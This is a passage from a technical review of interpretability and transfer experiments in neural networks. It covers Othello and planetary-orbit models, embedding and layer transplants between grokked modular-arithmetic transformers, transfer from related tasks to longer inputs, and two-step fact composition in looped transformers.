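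This doesn't contradict the edits to Othello-GPT. A model can hold an accurate board and use it to choose moves, but not rely on it when learning something new from 100 examples. A low score for distinguishing states is also weak evidence that the board is missing. The test sequences were all reorderings of the same ten moves, which makes many of the boards similar. A model that read all 64 squares correctly might still give similar boards similar labels, which would lower its score. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 500 examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer's score for distinguishing states rose from 0.62 to 0.85, while its score for respecting the state fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

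The three ordinary tasks come closer to measuring the benefit of reuse, and pretraining clearly helped on them. It cut the error rate from 24.6% to 4.4% on the task of identifying which colour has more discs. But the control used random weights, so some of this gain may not come from what the model learned about Othello. The inputs were also ordinary Othello games, so the tasks are new but the inputs are not out of distribution in the way that longer numbers are.

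Vafa and colleagues write that models with better scores on the random-label test also did better on these tasks. They combine the two scores into the ratio R/(1 − D), where R is the score for respecting the state and D the score for distinguishing states. They report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on the three tasks, but leave out the signs. Recomputing the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks, pretrained and untrained, gives the same sizes with a minus sign, meaning that networks with higher ratios did worse. Much of the negative correlation comes from one untrained recurrent network, which has a ratio of about 23 when no other is above 5, but the correlation is also negative among the five pretrained networks alone. In this experiment, the random-label test therefore did not identify the models most worth reusing.

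### Planets and the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to planetary orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is 1 for a perfect fit). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to

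m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them.

The transformer predicted the forces poorly. The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to see which law the predictions followed. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method that received the true masses and distances gave the correct law every time. The transformer had to work out the masses and distances from the orbit, so the comparison shows that it had not made them easily available. Testing whether pretraining reduced the number of examples needed would require a comparison with an untrained transformer.

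Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure comes from how Vafa and colleagues set up the model. That setup divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the transformer had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that a linear readout of the trained embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A model with a map this distorted can't reliably calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

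Liu and colleagues therefore gave the model plain coordinates and added noise in training to stop small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the model received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, the pattern reversed, and the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. The researchers describe the long-context model as following Kepler's approach of fitting ellipses to orbits, and the short-context model as following Newton's.

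The result for two positions is less surprising than it sounds. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r(t) is now the planet's position and a(t) its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The model receives the first two terms as input, so the only thing left to compute is the force term. If its vectors hold both inputs and the prediction, a linear probe can recover the components of the force by subtraction. All the orbits in this experiment also had the same central mass, so the model never had to infer a mass from the motion, as it did in the experiment by Vafa and colleagues.

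The reply shows that input format and context length can determine which structure a model learns. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would generalize better to situations unlike its training data. Their evidence for the forces comes from probes, and they did not fine-tune the two-position model on a new task. On ordinary orbits, the models with longer contexts predicted more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise.

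## Moving learned embeddings and layers into another model

Editing a model's vectors tests what its later layers can do with them. Researchers have also tested parts of a model by moving them into a new model and measuring how much faster the new model learns. They most often move the number embedding of a model trained on modular arithmetic, because that embedding's structure is unusually well understood.

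### Modular addition as rotation

Modular addition works like a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. The hours are 30° apart, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same position on the circle as 60°, where 2 is, so the sum wraps around without a separate step. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts adding angles in this way with using a slide rule, which adds numbers as lengths along a line.

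A network can store each angle in the embedding as a cosine and a sine. It then adds two angles α and β with the standard identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, the cosine is −0.87 and the sine is 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is the point at 60°. To pick an answer, the network scores each candidate c, at angle γ, by cos(α + β − γ). The correct answer (2) gets a score of 1, and its neighbours (1 and 3) each get 0.87.

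Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of all pairs, and it grokked after about 10,000 passes over the data. With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The model therefore uses five circles at once and places the number a at the angle

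360° × k × a / 113, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

If the five scores have equal weight, the correct answer gets a total of 5 and its neighbours get about −2. The model does use the circles, since removing these five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

This task uses arithmetic modulo 113, so its only numbers are 0 to 112, and a random 30% of the pairs contains all of them. Each held-out example is a new pair of numbers that appeared in training, so the task has no equivalent of a longer number.

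### Frozen parts from a related task

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 until the models grokked. The researchers then copied either the embedding or everything between the embedding and the readout into a new model, froze the copied part, and trained the rest on another task.

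Addition and subtraction embeddings each sped up learning of the other task. The multiplication embedding hindered both tasks, and the addition and subtraction embeddings hindered multiplication. In some unhelpful combinations, the new model failed even when trained on 90% of all pairs. Unlike the embeddings, internal layers from addition helped with learning multiplication, and vice versa.

A likely reason is that multiplication is also a rotation, but with the numbers in a different order. Modulo 5, for example, the successive powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1. Multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents, so 3 × 4 is 2³ × 2² = 2⁵, which is 2 modulo 5. Layers that add angles would work for both tasks, but the embedding has to order the numbers by value for addition and by exponent for multiplication. *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold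 Representation* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2024) bases its transfer method on this kind of shared structure, and reports that the embeddings of a multiplication model also form a circle.

Furuta and colleagues found that frozen subtraction layers did not help with any task they tested, including subtraction. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that the source model lacks the right structure, because here the source model had already solved the same task. The result also depends on the setup, since Park and colleagues reduced the average time to learn subtraction from 38,879 steps to 2,115 by freezing the two decoder blocks of a division model and training a new embedding and output layer. The models of Furuta and colleagues had no position encoding, which may have made it harder to handle an operation where order matters.

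For harder operations, Furuta and colleagues report the smallest share of all pairs that was enough for the model to grok. A dash means that no share was enough:

| Task (modulo 97) | From scratch | Addition embedding | Multiplication embedding | Addition layers | Multiplication layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | – | 30% | 30% |
| ab + b | 50% | – | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| (a + b)³ | 30% | 30% | – | – | – |
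| a³ + ab | 90% | – | – | – | – |

The first row comes close to measuring how many training examples reuse saves. A model with the addition embedding needed about 1,900 fewer of the 9,409 pairs to learn 2a + b, not counting the examples that trained the donor. The multiplication embedding, a control for training on a different task, prevented learning altogether, so the gain from the addition embedding must depend on what the donor learned.

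Furuta and colleagues also found that models can learn addition, subtraction and multiplication with a frozen random embedding. So an embedding organized for the wrong task can be worse than a random one, at least when the new model can't change it. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that frozen encoders trained on a + b are more useful for a − b if they have grokked.

### Taking the embedding from a weaker model

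These donors had already mastered their own tasks. *Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduces GrokTransfer, which takes the embedding from a model that still makes many mistakes. This is closer to reusing parts of a failing model. A different team trained the three-digit adder.

They first trained a simple network on addition modulo 113 with several fixed embeddings. When the embedding consisted of cosines and sines at chosen frequencies, the network generalized perfectly as soon as it had memorized the training pairs. With one-hot embeddings or general-purpose text embeddings from OpenAI, it generalized only after a long delay. Much of the delay in grokking therefore seems to be the time needed to find a suitable embedding.

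GrokTransfer gets this embedding from a small model trained on the same examples. The larger model's embedding table is a product of two matrices,

E = A · B.

A has one row per token and starts as the small model's embedding. B starts with random values and converts those vectors to the larger model's width. Training then adjusts both, so it can correct the embedding copied from the small model.

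Xu, Ni and colleagues analyse a case where the small model can't solve the task. Each input has 80,000 entries. The first two are 1 or −1, the rest are small noise, and the label is the product of the first two. This is the XOR problem, which asks whether two signs differ. A network with one hidden layer needs four neurons to solve it, one for each combination of signs. The researchers prove that three neurons can't get above 75%, and the network they trained reached about that level. Ignoring the noise and the scale of the weights, its neurons computed these sums:

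| First two entries | Label | −x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | −x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| −1, 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The neurons then replace negative sums with zero. For the input (1, 1), this leaves three zeros, so the small network can't recognize this case. But each row has different sums. GrokTransfer passes these to a wider network before the negative values become zero, so the wider network can separate all four cases. The researchers prove that one training step is enough for near-perfect test accuracy if the small network has found three of the four directions, as it did in their experiments.

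This model clearly contains more than its answers show. Its error comes from the step after the useful representation, and a larger model can replace that step. Nobody has shown the same for the three-digit adder.

In the main transformer experiment, the donor was a small feed-forward network that had reached only 30% test accuracy on modular addition, and the new model was an eight-layer transformer. Training the donor took 2.8 seconds and training the transformer took 71 seconds. Training the transformer from scratch took 393 seconds, about five times as long as both steps together. With the same method, a two-layer transformer reached 95% test accuracy only 46 passes over the data after it reached 95% training accuracy. The gap was 1,119 passes with GrokFast, a competing method that amplifies part of the gradient.

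Xu, Ni and colleagues copied embeddings from the same kind of donor at different points between 100 and 2,000 passes. The target generalized well and without much delay only if the donor had already begun to grok. An embedding from a donor that had only memorized the training pairs was not enough, so the benefit doesn't come from just any trained weights. But both models train on the same examples, so the experiment shows a saving in time rather than data.

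*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) gets this speed-up on modular addition without a donor, by constraining the architecture to make memorization harder. As with hand-written attention biases, a designer who already knows the structure can supply it directly. A donor is more useful when nobody knows which structure the task needs.

The embedding can also come from general language training. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) put the number embeddings from a pretrained GPT-2 into an otherwise randomly initialized model and froze them. Test accuracy on ordinary addition rose from about 54% to 100%. Embeddings from many pretrained models have strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. This may explain why general text embeddings did not help with addition modulo 113. The test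 used held-out pairs of numbers up to 260, with each number as a single token, so it did not measure whether the embedding helps with longer numbers.

### From two terms to three or four

Park and colleagues reused embeddings learned on two-term sums for longer sums. If each number is an angle, then a + b + c is three rotations instead of two, and the same circle works for any number of terms. They trained a model on a + b modulo 97, froze its embedding, and trained the other parts on sums of three or four terms. They did the same for products.

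Every group with a transferred embedding passed 99% test accuracy within the limit of 100,000 steps, while the groups trained from scratch did not get there on average:

| Task | Training examples | Average final accuracy, from scratch | Average steps to 99%, transferred embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-term sum | 10,000 | 32% | 29,491 |
| Three-term sum | 100,000 | 75% | 3,039 |
| Three-term sum | 300,000 | 81% | 10,303 |
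| Three-term product | 10,000 | 26% | 11,867 |
| Three-term product | 100,000 | 55% | 1,087 |
| Three-term product | 300,000 | 79% | 2,591 |
| Four-term sum | 100,000 | 64% | 3,559 |
| Four-term product | 100,000 | 67% | 1,737 |

The step counts varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 22,414 steps for the first row, that the exact ratios mean little. But the embedding clearly reduces the amount of data needed. With it, the models learned three-term sums from 10,000 examples, about 1% of the possible ones, while models without it reached only 81% on average with 300,000.

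These sums are longer in a different way from the ones the three-digit adder fails on. They have more terms, but each term is still one of the same 97 numbers. The new model also trains on sums of the length it has to solve, so the experiment does not test whether a model trained on two-term sums can add three terms without further training.

### Moving the internal layers too

Jia (2026), in *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, separated the contributions of the embedding, the readout and the internal blocks, meaning the attention and feed-forward layers between them. The donor had learned a + b modulo 113, and the new model had to learn 2a + b. Jia scaled the copied weights to the overall size of random ones, so that size alone couldn't explain a gain. For one-layer models, the results over 12 runs were:

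| Parts copied | Runs that succeeded | Average steps, capped at 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 27,950 |
| Blocks | 0 | 30,000 |
| Embedding | 12 | 4,221 |
| Readout | 12 | 2,596 |
| Embedding and readout | 12 | 1,675 |
| Embedding and blocks | 12 | 1,354 |
| Readout and blocks | 12 | 1,158 |
| All three | 12 | 1,058 |

A model succeeded once it had stayed above 90% accuracy for 21 checks, 50 steps apart, which takes at least about 1,000 steps. Counting the donor's training, the full transplant took 6,796 steps, about a quarter of the average for models trained from scratch.

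The blocks did not help on their own, but they did when transferred with the embedding or the readout. This makes sense if the blocks rotate points on particular circles, because that works only if the embedding places the numbers on those circles or the readout reads the result from them. Two-layer models, however, usually needed the embedding. With all three parts transferred, they first reached 95% accuracy after an average of 158 steps, compared with 1,283 with only the embedding and readout. With the readout and blocks but no embedding, only 2 of 12 runs reached 95% within 10,000 steps.

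As training continued, however, the fast two-layer models lost accuracy, and the average in the full transplant fell from 97.8% to a low of 19.2%. Restoring the blocks from before the fall raised it to 65.5%, while restoring the embedding and readout left it at 11.9%, so changes in the blocks caused most of the loss. Jia attributes these changes to the optimizer, whose updates can become too large once the gradients have shrunk. Some models trained from scratch had similar dips, so the transplant is not the only cause.

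Freezing more of the model prevented most of the loss. Over 1,500 further steps, accuracy in two-layer models fell by as much as 81 points with nothing frozen, 65 points with the embedding and readout frozen, and only 1 point with the first block frozen as well. The dips were often temporary, and models with only the embedding and readout frozen ended at 98.9% accuracy. Making updates smaller as progress slowed also kept models stable without freezing anything. Someone who reuses learned parts may therefore have to protect them after the new model has learned its task.

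Donor parts can also lower accuracy when nothing is frozen. In another experiment, the donor learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects, a and b. The target task was to apply a, b and the reverse of a in combination. A two-layer model with two attention heads reached 98.5% from scratch, 86.0% with the donor's embedding and readout, and 66.1% with all three donor parts. But in a model with four narrower heads and the same number of parameters, transplanting all three parts raised accuracy from 43.3% to 80.0%. With wider feed-forward layers, the two-head model reached 95.0% with all three parts. The effect of a donor part therefore depends on the model that receives it, as it did for attention patterns copied between image models.

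### Starting a subtraction model from an addition model

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) used numbers written digit by digit, as in the three-digit adder, rather than one token per number, as in modular arithmetic. They copied the weights of an accurate two-layer addition model into the first two layers of another model, usually a larger one, then trained that model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. They trained 14 models to do both operations this way and 9 from scratch.

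Quirke and colleagues conclude that starting from addition was effective because most of the models quickly reached high accuracy. But the models trained from scratch did well too, and the final error rates don't favour either group consistently:

| Digits | Subtraction errors per million, from scratch | Subtraction errors per million, from an addition model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 1,196 |
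| 9 | 33 | 4 |
| 10 | 295 | 7 |
| 11 | 13 | 1,120 |

Each cell shows the result for a single model, and the two models in each row differ in random seed, training time or both. The 10-digit models also differ in number of heads. The 11-digit model that started from an addition model also got 11,066 addition problems per million wrong, while the one trained from scratch got none wrong. The study does not report how many steps each group needed to reach a fixed accuracy, so it does not measure the benefit of reuse.

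In one model, the researchers had inserted 48 nodes from another model. A node is an attention head or feed-forward layer at one token position. After training, 42 of the inserted nodes contributed to addition, 40 to subtraction with a positive answer, and 29 to subtraction with a negative answer. Nodes that had added two digits now also subtracted them, and nodes that had handled carrying also handled borrowing.

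The addition weights worked as a starting point, but adapting them seems to be necessary. When the researchers restored the original weights of the heads and feed-forward layers every 100 steps, a six-digit model made 3,120 subtraction errors per million. The six-digit models that could change their inherited weights made at most 5.

### Tests outside the training range

Nearly all of these experiments test new examples from the range the receiving model trained on. Jia also moved parts between models that add handwritten digits and tested them on images neither model had seen, but these were still ordinary handwritten digits. The results show that an imperfect model can contain parts that speed up learning, but not that such parts fix failures on longer numbers.

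The three-digit adder may not need a better embedding, since it uses the same digit embeddings in every place and they already work in the lowest three. It lacks a computation that uses the thousands digits, which would have to come from the later layers. In the work on Attention Bias Calibration, researchers did test a transferred part on longer numbers, but that part was an attention pattern they had extended themselves. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Extrapolation by Association* that training on two related tasks together can also extend the range of lengths a model handles, but this doesn't move a trained part from one model to another.

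Another experiment by Park and colleagues comes closest to testing transferred embeddings on a new range. They again took the embedding from a model that had learned two-term arithmetic modulo 97, but trained the new model only on three-term problems with the numbers 0 to 79. With 10,000 examples, the new models passed 99% test accuracy after an average of 61,034 steps for sums and 10,679 for products. Models without the transferred embedding ended at 26% for sums and 29% for products.

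Park and colleagues do not say whether the test problems included the 17 numbers left out of training. If the problems drew on all 97 numbers, about 44% of them contained at least one of the 17, and a model could not have scored above 99% without solving most of those. The new layers would then have extended what they learned on part of the circle to the rest of it. The 17 numbers were new only to the receiving model, though, because the donor had already trained on them and learned their positions on the circle.

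Scoring the problems that contain a left-out number separately from the rest would settle the question. A useful control would be to shuffle the embeddings of those 17 numbers among themselves before training the new model. The training examples would stay the same, so if accuracy fell only on problems with a left-out number, the learned positions on the circle must have made the wider range possible.

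## One learned circuit shared across tasks or layers

A learned circuit can do two jobs within one model, as well as save training when moved into another. If two tasks use the same attention heads, training on long inputs for one task can help with the other. If two steps of a calculation use the same layers, the second step can use facts learned for the first.

### Training on a longer related task

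Cai and colleagues trained transformers with six layers and six heads per layer on short examples of a main task, mixed with longer examples of one or two related tasks. Each length below is the maximum used in training, counted in digits, characters or maze cells.

| Main task | Length | Related task | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 16 | Digit sums without carries; carries only | 32 |
| Addition | 16 | Subtraction | 32 |
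| Addition | 8 | Multiplication with written steps | 16 |
| Copying a string | 16 | Finding the character after a given substring | 32 |
| Reversing a string and switching its case | 16 | Reversing; switching case | 32 |
| Tracing a depth-first search of a maze | 32 | Finding the shortest path | 64 |

Models trained only on the main task failed on inputs longer than those they had trained on. Models that also trained on the related task handled longer inputs in all three domains, often up to the related task's length. In the mazes, transfer also worked with the two tasks' roles reversed, and training on long search traces helped models find shortest paths.

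Longer inputs alone were not enough. Training on a task that has the same format as addition but only copies the first number did not improve addition, and training on string reversal did not improve string copying.

The first row of the table suggests why a related task can help. The answer to 349 + 705, written in reverse, is 4501. The digit sums without carries are 4400 and the carries are 0101, and adding these two strings digit by digit gives 4501. The model therefore learns both components of long addition from the related tasks and only has to learn from short sums how to combine them. The gain was smaller with just one of the two tasks, and the digit sums helped more than the carries.

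The gain is limited and unreliable. Accuracy on addition stayed low above 32 digits, where neither the main task nor the related ones had any training examples. Cai and colleagues trained each combination from five random starts on the same data, and some starts showed much less transfer than others. Within a single run, accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits also rose and fell during training.

The researchers also varied both training lengths between 4 and 256, with three random starts each. The average difference in accuracy between the two tasks across test lengths was smallest when the related task's training length was between 0.5 and 2 times the main task's. Transfer weakens once the related task is more than about twice as long. Transfer isn't necessarily strong across the whole 0.5 to 2 range, because two tasks with the same training length can have similar accuracy without any transfer,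 and a shorter related task has no extra range to transfer.

General language training can have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues took checkpoints of SmolLM-360M, a small open language model, from between 160,000 and 2.56 million steps of pretraining, and fine-tuned them on addition and finding shortest paths through mazes. Later checkpoints did better on longer inputs after fine-tuning. The model could hardly add before fine-tuning, and the maze tokens were new to it, so it hadn't already learned these tasks. But later checkpoints had also trained on more long text of every kind, so the trend doesn't identify which learned structure helps.

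### Whether the tasks share attention heads

Cai and colleagues looked for shared structure by comparing the two tasks' attention patterns and measuring how much each task depends on each head. To measure this dependence, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average over a batch of examples and recorded the drop in accuracy. This gave each task a 6 × 6 table of scores.

As transfer improved during training, both measures became more similar across tasks in the arithmetic pairs, but only the head scores did in the string pairs. Neither measure tracked transfer when addition was paired with copying the first number.

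This correlation doesn't show that sharing heads causes the transfer. Some other change during training, such as better handling of distant positions, could produce both. The way heads are scored could also create part of the correlation. A head's score is the accuracy lost without it, so every head scores close to zero at lengths where the model still fails the main task. Once the model succeeds at those lengths, the scores rise and may look more like the related task's scores, whatever caused the success.

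Researchers could test whether the shared heads cause the transfer by ablating the heads that subtraction needs at 17 to 32 digits, then measuring addition accuracy separately on short and long numbers. If those heads cause the transfer, accuracy should fall much more on long addition than on short addition, and removing the same number of other heads should reduce accuracy on long addition less. If accuracy falls equally at both lengths, the heads are useful for arithmetic generally and don't explain the transfer to longer numbers.

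### Two-step questions about known facts

Models can also fail to share knowledge between their own layers. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied questions that combine two facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", where Michelle is the bridge between the facts. The model receives only "Barack, wife, born" and has to answer "1964" directly.

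The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities. During training, 5% of the facts appeared only individually, never as part of a two-step question. The in-distribution (ID) test used new combinations of the other facts, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) test combined facts from that 5%.

The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, and until then its in-distribution accuracy never exceeded 9.2%. With about 50 times as much training, in-distribution accuracy came close to 100%, a clear case of grokking. Out-of-distribution accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

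To find out how the grokked model answers, Wang and colleagues applied its readout to vectors from intermediate layers and swapped vectors between runs. In the example, the steps are:

1. Layers 1 to 5 look up Barack's wife. The vector at the position of "wife" then encodes Michelle.
2. Over the same layers, the vector at "born" keeps the second relation for later.
3. Layers 6 to 8 bring Michelle and "born" together and look up 1964.
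4. The readout turns the last vector at "born" into the answer.

The second lookup happens in the upper layers, so these layers need their own copy of Michelle's birth year. Training stores a copy there only if some training question uses that fact as its second step. The lower layers can answer "Michelle, born" by themselves, so training doesn't push a set-aside fact into the upper layers. On OOD questions, the model still finds Michelle halfway through, but its upper layers don't contain her birth year.

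Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by setting aside only one of the two facts. Their model eventually improved on questions where only the first fact came from the set-aside group, but it never learned to answer those where the second did.

Comparison questions don't have this problem. When Wang and colleagues asked a model which of two entities is older, it grokked the task and also succeeded on set-aside facts. The lower layers look up both ages, one at each entity's position, and the upper layers only compare them. Because the model needs both facts at the same depth, one copy of each is enough.

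The three-digit adder would have a similar limitation across digit places if it learned a separate procedure for each one.

### Making the facts available to the second step

One solution is to use the same weights twice. If layers 5 to 8 are copies of layers 1 to 4, a fact that the model can look up in the first pass is also there in the second. The resulting model is called a looped or recurrent-depth transformer, and it computes

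h(r+1) = f(h(r)),

where h(r) holds the vectors after r passes and f is the same block of layers each time. Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights in this way made OOD success possible, though it came much later in training than ID success.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) measured how training time depends on the number of passes through a four-layer block. With one pass, the model never solved the out-of-distribution questions. With two passes, it needed about 7,000 epochs (runs through the training data) to solve them, and with four passes about 2,000. Four passes required twice as much computation per example as two, but training still took fewer hours. An ordinary eight-layer model, which used the same amount of computation as the two-pass model, stayed at zero accuracy on these questions.

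In the looped models, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rose only after in-distribution (ID) accuracy was almost perfect. Someone who stopped training as soon as ID accuracy reached that level would conclude that the model couldn't generalize. Training the ordinary model for longer doesn't improve its OOD accuracy.

These looped models were trained from scratch, so they don't show whether a failed model is worth reusing. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing this by taking an ordinary model that had failed and continuing to train only its upper layers, from layer 5 onwards, on the set-aside facts. These layers received each fact as internal vectors for the entity and the relation, in the form those vectors take during a two-step question. The model's accuracy on the OOD questions it had failed rose substantially, even though the researchers added no two-step questions about these facts.

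The lower layers and the general method of combining facts were reusable, and the upper layers mainly lacked the facts. The experiment shows that the repair can leave the lower half of the model unchanged, but it doesn't measure the full benefit of reuse, which would require a matched control with different starting weights.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, closed the out-of-distribution (OOD) gap in an ordinary eight-layer model by changing only its training data. They repeated each individual fact with a placeholder token that moves it to the position where the model performs the second step. On a smaller set of 200 entities, the model reached complete OOD accuracy without training on any two-step questions about the set-aside facts.

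They removed parts of this training data to see what the result depends on:

- When only the set-aside facts appeared in the new position, OOD accuracy did not rise.
- When all the other facts but only some of the set-aside ones appeared there, OOD success was partial.
- When the researchers removed all two-step questions, the model failed on ID questions too.

The first result is the most informative for reuse: the model needed to see both the set-aside facts and facts it was learning to combine in the right position. Venuto and Venuto hypothesize that, inside the model, this shared format connects the learned method to the new facts. In larger experiments with 2,000 entities, partial exposure didn't restore OOD accuracy at all, so the method may need nearly complete coverage.

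### Results that the next step can read

A model can have the facts in the right layers and still fail to use the first step's result in the second step. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a looped model. Its two-step training questions covered only one of two non-overlapping sets of 500 entities. The model scored 71.1% on new questions about that set and 8.3% on questions about the other.

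After the first pass, the readout assigned the correct bridge a probability of almost 1 on both sets. But the vector encoding the bridge was quite different from the bridge's own embedding, with a cosine similarity of 0.33 on the first set and 0.27 on the second (1 would mean the same direction). The block had learned to look up facts from clean embeddings, but in the second pass it received this different vector.

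Fu and colleagues corrected this without training. Between the passes, they replaced the vector h at the bridge position with

(1 − α)h + αe,

where e is the normalized embedding of whichever entity the readout ranks highest. With α = 0.1, OOD accuracy rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about 0.5, accuracy on both sets was close to 100%.

This is strong evidence that a failing model can contain reusable structure. The correction adds no examples, changes no weights, and takes the bridge from the model's own prediction. It also worked far more reliably than the maze edits that added a connection. The researchers relied on knowing where the bridge would appear and that its embedding was the right form for the next lookup, but they did not supply the facts or the answer.

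It is less clear why this model needed the correction when the looped models of Kohli and colleagues did not. Fu and colleagues point out that their two sets of entities are completely separate, which makes the test harder. Their training data also had fewer two-step questions per fact in the first set, only two compared with about seven in Kohli and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues found that this ratio strongly affects how quickly a model groks, so more two-step questions might also have narrowed the gap.

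A model can learn a common format between layers by itself. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) tracked this in a two-layer model that learns to continue a repeated segment of tokens. The model develops an induction circuit, a copying mechanism made of two heads. The circuit works only if the second head reads the same directions that the first head writes to in the vector passed between layers.

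The researchers measured the match by comparing the ten main directions that the first head writes to (the columns of a matrix V) with the ten that the second head reads (the columns of U). The score is the largest singular value of UᵀV, which is 1 if the two sets share a direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score rose abruptly after about 2,000 training steps, as did accuracy on longer segments and a different mix of tokens. A one-layer model never learned the rule. The two-layer model failed to generalize within 20,000 steps when trained on fewer than about 740 different segments, although it could memorize small sets.

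The timing evidence is only correlational, but Song and colleagues also intervened in pretrained language models. They swapped the matrices that determine what a head attends to. Swaps between induction heads changed the probability of correct copying only slightly, while using matrices from non-induction heads reduced it a lot. They then restricted a quarter of all heads to a small shared set of directions, 50 in GPT-2, and accuracy fell only slightly. Removing those directions instead reduced accuracy much more. Heads that use a common format are therefore partly interchangeable, at least for copying.

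### Teaching the model that a bridge equals itself

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tried to create a common format with very simple training examples. In their data, a leads to b and b leads to c. An ordinary model learns b as an answer in the first fact and as an input in the second, and nothing requires it to connect the two. When the researchers replaced b in the second question with the model's vector for the first answer, the model couldn't find c.

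They therefore added "identity bridges", examples in which the input and the answer are both b. Models then answered two-step questions even though the training data had contained none. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, these examples are necessary and align the two roles of b.

But the alignment doesn't have to produce two-step reasoning. Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified model whose scores for the possible answers are just a sum,

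score = W(a) + W(r₁) + W(r₂),

where each token contributes one row of a matrix W. Such a model can't look up b first and then use it to find c. Identity training makes the row for b favour both b and c, and gradient descent tends to find solutions in which related rows share structure, so the row for a comes to favour c as well. The relations only select which group of entities the answer comes from. The researchers conclude that the model has learned a direct link from a to c, and that standard transformers tend to use the same shortcut.

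The shortcut works less well when each subject has several possible answers. With one first-step relation, OOD accuracy was close to 100%, but it fell steadily as the number of these relations rose to nine. In the sum above, a relation adds the same amount to an answer's score whatever the preceding subject, so it can't easily select a different answer for each subject. Accuracy also closely followed the share of bridge entities that had an identity example, which suggests the model learned separate links for individual entities instead of a general rule.

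Starting from smaller weights or using stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, made the harder versions more successful. Either change also brought the vectors for the first answer and for b closer together, so these models may rely less on the shortcut. When Venuto and Venuto trained on their more complex data with identity bridges but no two-step questions, they got no two-step generalization.

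### Running the shared layers for longer

A looped model can run its block more times at test time than it did in training, which might let it answer questions with more steps. Kohli and colleagues trained models on questions of up to 12 steps. With extra passes at test time, models trained with six passes could answer questions of up to 14 steps, and models trained with eight passes could answer questions of up to 19. With the original number of passes, the models did poorly on longer questions, so they needed extra computation to use part of what they had learned. Too many passes, however, reduced accuracy.

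Learning the first few steps took by far the most training. One model needed more than 1.3 million updates to learn questions of up to four steps, then learned much longer ones quickly. A model that had reached 20 steps needed as few as 50 updates on 21-step questions to exceed 90% accuracy, although it might have been able to answer some of those questions before the updates if given more passes.

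In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) tested whether looped models apply the same rule beyond their training range. They trained the models on chains of up to 11 steps. In one design, they replaced the vector for an intermediate entity with one from another chain. The model continued correctly from the new entity in 91% of cases at the fifth step and in 56% at the twelfth, which was beyond the training range.

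In another design, the model marks which relations it has already used. When Liang and colleagues made the relation at step 14 look used, accuracy at that step fell to 9.4%. Adding back a direction estimated from steps 5 to 11 restored it to 93.8%, the same as without any intervention. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The model therefore used a signal from inside the training range to control a step outside it.

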